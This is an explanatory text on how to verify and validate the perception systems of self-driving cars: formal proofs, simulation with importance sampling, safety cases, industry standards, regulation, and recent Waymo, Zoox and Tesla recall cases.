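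Bound-propagation tools do better by limiting each neuron with a straight line in $x$:

$$h_1 \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1-x}{2}$$

When the verifier adds these limits, $x$ cancels out. The sum of the two neurons is at most 1, so $m$ is at least 0.5 and the label cannot change.

The verifier could also split the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive, $h_2$ is zero and $m$ is $1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.5. The same bound holds when $x$ is negative. Splitting gives exact answers, but a network with $n$ such neurons can have up to $2^n$ cases.

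Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits cases only when necessary. They used it to check networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons, so checking every case separately would have been impossible.

Newer tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's networks range in size from a few hundred neurons to the 138 million weights of VGG-16, an image classifier.

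The difficulty of a proof depends on both the number of weights and how much of the image may change. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that methods of this kind are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that can vary. They doubt that traditional verification will scale to modern networks and recommend statistical guarantees instead.

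### Why an unchanged label can still be wrong

A program that labels every image "not pedestrian" would miss every pedestrian, yet it would pass every test of this kind because no change to the pixels alters its answer.

In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Wang, Huang and colleagues analysed small networks that decide whether a handwritten digit is even (an output near 0) or odd (near 1). For 100 images, they proved that small changes to the pixels could move one network's output by no more than 0.29. Turning this bound into a guarantee for a vehicle requires an assumption, which they state explicitly, that the network is exactly right on the unchanged image. If the network wrongly reads a 7 as even and gives an output of 0, the same proof shows that it will still call the 7 even after small changes to the pixels.

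The permitted changes are also much smaller than ordinary changes in a street scene. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a verifier might allow each pixel to change by up to 2. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves sideways by one pixel in front of a pale wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat can change by 150. The proof does not cover the resulting image, although a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

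Developers could prove that the label stays the same within a small region around each of their 10,000 test images, but the next image from the road would almost certainly lie outside all of these regions. The proofs would still help against faint sensor noise or an attacker who can make only tiny changes.

Proofs are more valuable where engineers can state the correct answer for a whole range of inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so engineers can require, for example, that a network never advises turning towards an aircraft in a certain position. Nobody can write a comparable rule for all images of pedestrians.

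### Proving something about a vehicle that makes errors

Engineers can, however, specify what the vehicle should do, for example stop within five seconds when someone is in the road. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore measure how often perception makes each kind of error and calculate whether the vehicle stays safe despite the errors. Their method has three steps:

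1. Engineers divide the vehicle's possible positions and speeds into small ranges, called tiles. They run the perception system many times in each tile and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each error.
2. A program finds the error probabilities within these intervals that are worst for safety. It then calculates the chance that the vehicle still does what the specification requires.
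3. Engineers collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the original intervals.

This gives an assessor two separate figures, neither of which a robustness proof for single images provides. One measures safety if the intervals are right, and the other measures whether the intervals apply in the new place.

Both test cases were small. In one, a simulated agent moved across a square towards a target whose position it could estimate only roughly. In the other, a network estimated the position of a car in a simple video game, where the car has to gain speed between two hills.

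In the comparison of environments, the agent succeeded in every trial, while the method guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. When Peper and colleagues distorted the estimates enough to reduce the success rate to about 50% or less, the calculated probability that the intervals still applied fell to zero. They left out smaller distortions because it was unclear whether the intervals should apply to them.

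The guarantee also depended heavily on tile size. In one comparison, it rose from 3.6% with tiles one unit wide to 99.98% with tiles half a unit wide.

Peper and colleagues say the method's most obvious limitation is scale. The agent's position has two coordinates, each divided into 24 ranges, which makes 576 tiles. Adding one pedestrian's position and velocity, divided the same way, would make about 191 million tiles. Engineers would then need about 38 billion measurements to match the 200 per tile used for the agent.

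Two simplifications would also matter on a road. The method summarizes how well the intervals fit a new environment by the median across tiles, so the fit could be poor in nearly half of them. The model also draws each perception error from the probabilities for the current tile, regardless of earlier errors, so it will underestimate the danger if, for example, a dark coat causes ten misses in a row.

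### Simulating rare events

A simulator can create dangerous situations as often as engineers like, but they then have to correct for having made them too common. Importance sampling does this by giving each simulated drive a weight. If $p(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate after $n$ drives is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

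where $C(x_i)$ is 1 if drive $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps in front of the car on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits that person 20% of the time. The true crash rate is then one in 50,000 drives. Engineers who do not know this rate set the simulator to include such a pedestrian in half of all drives. In 1,000 simulated drives they see about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is

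$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00002$$

which is one in 50,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need about 5.5 million simulated drives for the same precision.

Published studies also report speed-ups of this size. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results to correct for this. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real car on a track, but the dangerous traffic around it was simulated, so the car did not have to recognize those vehicles in camera images.

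In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues simulated a driving system that used rendered images. Their method was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary random simulation. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that perception caused the smaller speed-up, but an assessor should not assume a thousandfold speed-up for a system that includes it.

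The weights correct only for situations that the simulator contains. If the car crashes when someone carries a large mirror, and the simulator has no mirrors, the estimate will omit those crashes however many drives the engineers simulate. The engineers also need road data to set $p(x)$. If dark coats are ten times as common in winter as in that data, the estimated crash rate for these encounters is ten times too low for winter. The standard error of 9.5% doesn't account for either error.

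### Whether simulated failures have the same causes

Even when a simulator contains the right situations, the classifier may respond differently to simulated images. Suppose developers recreate their 10,000 test images in a simulator. The classifier makes 50 errors on the real images and 50 on the copies, but only five scenes cause errors in both versions. The error rates are equal and the labels agree in 99.1% of the scenes, but the simulator has reproduced only a tenth of the real failures. Developers should therefore compare the errors scene by scene.

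A network can also give the same answer for different reasons. It might recognize a real pedestrian by the legs and the simulated copy by an unnaturally sharp outline. If developers then simulate fog, which blurs the outline, the result may not show how the network handles real fog.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences using 96 real driving scenes. Ten image generators each made a synthetic version of every scene. The images were then processed by three networks, one that predicts a steering angle, one that marks the drivable area, and one that marks lane lines.

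For each image, a program searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels it changed most indicate which parts of the image the output depends on. Safaei and colleagues then compared these parts of each real image with those of its copy.

Similar outputs were poor evidence that the network relied on similar parts of the image. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the copy scored relatively well on appearance and output while the network relied on relatively different parts of the image, compared with 13.5% expected if the two kinds of similarity were unrelated. The rank correlation between agreement in output and difference in the parts used was also weak, at 0.22 for steering, −0.14 for the drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines.

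Safaei and colleagues checked that their measure could detect a known difference. They trained one copy of the steering network to use an artificial patch in the corner of the image and another to keep using the road. On 60 test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network, but the measured difference in reasons was about twice as large for the copy that used the patch.

The measure is less reliable for judging a particular simulator. When Safaei and colleagues used a second method to find the important pixels, the two methods agreed well for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). Many of the synthetic images were also poor copies of the real ones. With the basic generator, the drivable areas marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average, so an ordinary comparison of outputs would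 already have raised doubts about that generator.

The study did not include a pedestrian classifier, and its scenes came from only five recorded sequences, three in the main comparison and two in further checks. Safaei and colleagues recommend rejecting or investigating simulation results when the difference is large, but not treating a small difference as proof of safety. The developers of the pedestrian classifier could start by testing it on simulated copies of the real road scenes in which it missed people. If it recognizes most of those people in the copies, the developers should not use that simulator to estimate how often it misses people.

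### Doers, checkers and fallbacks

Developers can also add a safeguard that works while the car is driving. In a doer/checker design, a complex program (the doer) plans the drive, and a simpler one (the checker) checks each plan. If a plan fails the check, a fallback takes over and, for example, stops the car. Koopman and Wagner recommended this design because engineers can apply strict safety methods to a small checker more easily than to a large learned system.

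A checker can require the lidar to show enough free space ahead for the car to stop, without having to recognise pedestrians or any other object. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres. This rule is easy to inspect, but steam or a plastic bag can trigger it needlessly, and unnecessary stops may cause rear-end collisions.

The checker needs its own evidence about the surroundings. Suppose the doer proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours. If the checker catches 99% of these plans, one gets through every 100,000 hours. But if both programs use the same list of objects, and half of the dangerous plans happen because a person is missing from that list, the checker will approve that half. A dangerous plan then gets through about once in 2,000 hours.

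The same limit applies to formal driving rules. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model defines safe distances to other road users, and Mobileye claims that a car following it will never cause an accident through its driving decisions. Mobileye counts perception failures separately, because a car cannot keep a safe distance from someone it has not detected.

The fallback needs testing too, since a detector of unfamiliar images can trigger it but can't make it safe. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but can be deadly on a motorway or a railway crossing. If the main computer has failed, the fallback may have to steer to a safe place using fewer sensors.

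To show that the checker misses fewer than 1% of dangerous plans, the developers need about 300 independent examples, and the checker must catch all of them. If one dangerous plan occurs every 1,000 hours, collecting that many would take about 300,000 hours of driving. The developers can get examples much faster by deleting pedestrians from the doer's object list in recorded drives and counting how often the checker intervenes. But most pedestrians deleted at random will be clearly visible to the checker's sensors, whereas those the doer misses on its own are more likely to be small, distant or half hidden. The developers should therefore start with people the doer actually missed, and report the checker's results on them separately.

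## Assembling the safety case and checking it against the fleet

Because no single test or proof shows that a car is safe, developers combine evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a claim about the whole vehicle and divide it into smaller claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. An assessor can then question each step separately, just as an assessor could question the steel samples and weather records used in the calculation for a roof.

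### A short argument for the pedestrian classifier

Suppose the developers of the invented classifier want to claim that, on city streets in daylight, their car fails to recognize a pedestrian and hits them at most once in 500,000 hours. This rate follows from the formula $\lambda = e\,q\,s$ and the first three claims in the table. The last column marks the steps that rest on judgement.

| Claim | Evidence | Judgement |
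|---|---|---|
| The car has to brake for a pedestrian at most twice an hour | Logs from a random sample of drives | Future routes will resemble past ones |
| The classifier misses the person ten times in a row in at most one encounter in 100,000 | 300,000 labelled encounters without such a run | The encounters are independent and typical, and shorter runs are harmless |
| A lidar-based checker prevents at least 90% of the resulting collisions | Tests on people the classifier missed | The lidar will detect people missed in future equally well |
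| The car drives only in the tested conditions | Tests of the software that keeps it to city streets in daylight | The engineers have listed every condition that matters |
| One such collision in 500,000 hours is acceptable | Crash statistics for human drivers | How much risk the public should bear |

The table omits the 0.5% test error because testing on separate images does not measure how often the classifier misses the same person ten times in a row.

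Combining claims also reduces confidence. To have 95% confidence in the first three claims together, we need about 98.3% confidence in each, which raises the number of encounters needed from 300,000 to about 410,000. More encounters of the same kind would not resolve the doubts in the last column.

### What a good test result has to imply

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, set out a safety-case pattern for learned components and apply it to pedestrian recognition. They mark six points where developers have to justify a step: the assumptions about the vehicle's surroundings and other components, the performance targets for the network, the training method, the training data, the test data and the test results. At the last of these points, the developers are claiming that

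$$E(s) > t \;\Rightarrow\; P(G \mid A) > c$$

Here $E(s)$ is the result on a sample $s$ of test images, such as the share labelled correctly, and $t$ is the pass mark. $A$ stands for the assumptions about the input, $G$ for the safety requirement, and $c$ for the probability with which the network has to meet it. A test can show that the result is above the pass mark, but the developers still have to argue that this implies the required performance on the road. That argument works only if the sample can expose dangerous faults and represents the conditions of use, the test score is related to safety, and the result also holds for causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

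Burton and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network trained on street images. They chose ten of its internal channels that responded mainly to the lower half of the body, then masked the lower bodies of pedestrians in 383 test images. Masking reduced the share of cases in which the channels were active from 80–85% to 5–25%. A count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed what the network was responding to. The experiment does not show how much the final label depends on these channels, but an assessor could use the result to ask for a separate test on people whose legs are hidden by parked cars.

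### Four standards for a learned component

The car industry has four main standards that bear on such an argument, and each leads to a different question about the pedestrian classifier:

| Standard | Subject | Question about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | What happens if a memory error changes a weight? |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficient performance without a fault | What happens if everything works as designed but low sun hides a pedestrian? |
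| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Do the training and test data include low sun, and who checked the labels? |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Why does the evidence support the claim, and what would show that the claim is false? |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development process. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that expose a weakness in the design. They then have to reduce the known dangers and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion they have chosen and justified.

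ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the data, design, testing and monitoring of AI components, and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness tests. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) considers it the most comprehensive guidance on the specific risks of machine learning. UL 4600 requires developers to justify their safety claims but does not prescribe a particular test. It also requires them to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements during use that would show a claim in the safety case to be wrong. For the classifier, one indicator could be the number of encounters with ten misses in a row.

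None of the four standards sets a maximum error rate for perception. ISO 26262 does set a target for random hardware failures, which at level D is less than one failure per 100 million hours. That target covers a broken memory chip but not a working network that mistakes a pedestrian for a mailbox.

### Rating the limitations of a network

In a risk assessment published in April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues consider five limitations of the networks in a car's perception system: poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that people cannot explain, physically implausible outputs such as floating pedestrians, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. They rate each twice, once as a safety hazard under ISO 26262 and once as an opening for an attacker under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

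Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and sensitivity to small changes are among the most serious limitations. Implausible outputs seem less important for safety but more important for security, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, not based on incident data or a panel of experts.

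Such judgements can change the result considerably. Suppose missing a pedestrian could be fatal and no driver can intervene. The usual guidance leads to level D if the situation makes up more than 10% of driving time, level C for 1% to 10%, and level B below 1%. For the same weakness in the same network, engineers could therefore arrive at level D if they define the situation as "darkness" and level B if they define it as "heavy rain in darkness".

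Another rating depends on whether the vehicle has a driver. Pavlitska and colleagues assume that a driver may be able to regain control when the network reports an obstacle that does not exist. Nobody can do this in a robotaxi, so its developers would have to rate the hazard as harder to control. The assessment is useful as a list of hazards to examine, but developers should check its ratings against their own vehicle before using them in a safety case.

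### Rules in the UN, the EU, the UK and the US

Existing UN rules cover only part of automated driving. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It sets a minimum distance at which the car must detect objects ahead, but no limit on how often the car may miss one. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June. Rules adopted in June normally take effect the following January, so the new regulation would apply from 2027 at the earliest. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests, and monitoring after the vehicle enters service.

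In the EU, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, comes closest to a numerical safety target. It suggests one death in ten million hours of operation as an indication of acceptable risk, but lets manufacturers justify other measures. The figure is for the whole vehicle, and the invented car would exceed it if one in ten of its collisions with unrecognized pedestrians were fatal, because those collisions alone would cause one death in five million hours. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for type-approved vehicles to vehicle law.

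The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it specifies no error rate for perception. The government plans to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and do not need approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks compliance afterwards. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that the federal brake standard still requires a foot control, which Tesla's Cybercab lacks. NHTSA proposed a change for automated vehicles in June 2026, but Primary Ignition does not expect it to take effect before 2028. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to finalize competency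 standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's term ends.

A 2024 federal rule on automatic emergency braking includes track tests with pedestrian dummies, but no federal rule limits the error rate for perception on the road. NHTSA can still investigate a defect and press for a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means new software. States can also restrict where driverless cars operate, as California did with Waymo.

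### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Within a year, it had to stop freeway service twice because its cars drove into construction zones:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
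|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall, covering 3,871 cars |
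| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Cars begin returning to freeways |
| 29 June | All cars capable of driverless operation have the new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows its operating conditions to reduce encounters with closures; a car tries to pass police vehicles that are slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway |
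| 9 November | Three more cars drive through coned-off lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed freeway lanes |

The account of events up to July comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo describes the defect. Waymo attributed the April events to cars not recognizing the closure signs. It said the May events may have happened because the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

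The second cause is a planning fault. A car might recognize a row of cones and still drive between them to keep away from another vehicle. If this explained half of the entries, even a perfect classifier would prevent at most the other half. The report does not break down the seven May entries by cause, so an assessor cannot tell how many were due to perception.

In its first NHTSA recall report, filed on 17 June, Waymo promised to add details once it had deployed a remedy. The amended version of 2 July describes software that recognizes construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo had also improved its handling of planned closures and given its remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. These measures address both causes. But the report contains no test results, such as the number of closures the new software had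 passed without error, so a reader cannot judge whether Waymo had enough evidence to return to freeways on 25 June.

The problem came back. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October, including the three on 9 November, and that the new recall covers about 4,500 cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban stays in force until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The department has not published a failure rate that the cars must meet.

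Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It restricted freeway trips in its other cities while it evaluated the cars' performance. It said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel and was working with the state to resume service. It also said its cars still safely make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo adds that its technology greatly reduces crashes with injuries and that none of the closed-lane events involved a collision. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the recall.

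Waymo's cars have a low overall rate of injury crashes but could still have a serious weakness in construction zones, which make up a small part of their driving. The absence of collisions in 11 entries is also weak evidence, because up to 24% of such entries could still end in a collision even if the 11 were independent. The entries probably were not independent, because all the cars run similar software and several entered on the same day.

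After the June recall, Koopman questioned the credibility of Waymo's process for validating fixes (*A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*). He also asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning had made the fixes harder. The November events strengthen his criticism of the validation process, but they do not show that the software's design is to blame.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed for a stopped bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covered software released before 5 November 2025. On 12 January 2026 another car passed a bus picking up children in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix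 had failed, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo deployed it.

### Smoke and glare

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software on 105 cars in July 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty car that drove into a fire scene on 20 June. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet put out cones. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event in its records. It took extra steps to keep its cars away from fires and installed new software on 15 July.

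The recall shows that a company can act on a single event. But one event gives almost no information about how often the fault occurs, and the cars were unlikely to encounter many more burning buildings in the 25 days before the update, so evidence for such a fix has to come mostly from simulation, recorded data and tests with artificial smoke. The problem also extends beyond smoke. According to The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the head of NHTSA told companies that the agency had documented several cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes.

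Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, so it should detect when glare, fog or dust impairs their view, and the driver then has to take over. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from NHTSA's investigation of the system, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

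Tesla has developed an update for the software that monitors visibility. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in more depth. The analysis was still in progress in October and covered about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The agency has not concluded that the system is defective. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla which conditions the system cannot recognize, how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how much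 time passes between the first loss of visibility and the alert. It also asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes.

### What to log

The developers of the pedestrian classifier need similar data for their own fleet. For each serious event, the car should save the sensor data from before and after it, the labels and scores, the tracks, the candidate plans and the reason the software selected one. With these records, the developers could tell whether a car failed to recognize a construction zone or recognized it and drove in anyway. They also need to know the software version, the place, the conditions and whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm.

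To find people the classifier missed, the company can look for objects that only the lidar detected and have people label a random sample of video. Reports from police, road crews and passengers can reveal other cases. The company should also count the situations the cars handle correctly. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a failure rate of one in 100 if the cars had met 1,100 closures, and one in 10,000 if they had met 110,000.

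### When to restrict operation

The company should decide before launch which results will make it restrict the cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and meet two pedestrians an hour they must brake for. At the claimed rate of one run of ten misses per 100,000 encounters, the fleet should average one such run every five days. Three or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 870 days, so the company should restrict the cars if that happens.

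The company should act on a single occurrence of the most dangerous events rather than wait for statistics. If a driverless car enters a lane where people are working, the claim that it stays out of such lanes is false, and the company should suspend driving in similar conditions until it knows the cause.

The car must be able to apply the restriction without the faulty component. If it fails to recognize construction zones, an instruction to avoid them will not help. But it can avoid freeways altogether, because its map shows where they are. A list of planned closures from the road authorities would allow a narrower restriction, but the list would omit emergency closures and misplaced cones. A company that chooses the narrower restriction needs evidence that the list is complete and that the cars follow it.

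The restriction also has to cover every situation that could share the same cause. In April Waymo's cars drove past signs on ramps, and in May they drove between cones on the freeway itself. If the company doesn't know why its cars drive through one kind of closure, it should assume they may drive through others.

### Evidence for returning to service

Before the cars return, the developers should test the fix in several steps:

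1. They run the old and new software on data from every known event. The old version should reproduce the failure, and the new one should avoid it. Once the new version steers differently, the recorded images no longer match its position, so the developers have to simulate the rest of the drive.
2. They test the new version on closures that nobody used to develop the fix, including different cities, cone layouts, weather and traffic.
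3. They repeat the earlier tests for pedestrians and other hazards, and count how often the car brakes for an imaginary construction zone.
4. They drive past real closures with a trained person behind the wheel, and count each time that person has to prevent an entry as a failure.
5. They return a small part of the fleet first, with a written limit on the number of failures that will end the trial.

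By the 3/p rule, the developers need 3,000 independent closures (not repeated passes of the same one) without an entry to show that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000. Even then, a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a night could enter one every night. The developers would need more than a million such closures to show that the fleet would enter fewer than one a year.

No company could collect that many before returning to service. The new safety case therefore also has to rely on measures that do not require the car to recognize the zone, such as closure lists, checks by remote staff or a ban on freeway trips at night, when crews often close lanes. The developers have to test these measures too. After the entries on 5 November, Waymo narrowed its operating conditions, and three days later three more cars drove into closed lanes.

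Someone outside the team that wrote the fix should decide whether the evidence is enough. That person should also ask which claim in the old safety case turned out to be wrong and how the new one differs. For example, a company might have argued that its cars recognize closure signs because they did so in 5,000 recorded cases. If all those signs stood beside surface streets, new software does not correct the argument, and the company needs test data from freeway ramps. NHTSA can demand a description of a remedy, as it did in its letter about Waymo's recall for flooded roads, but an assessor also needs the test results.
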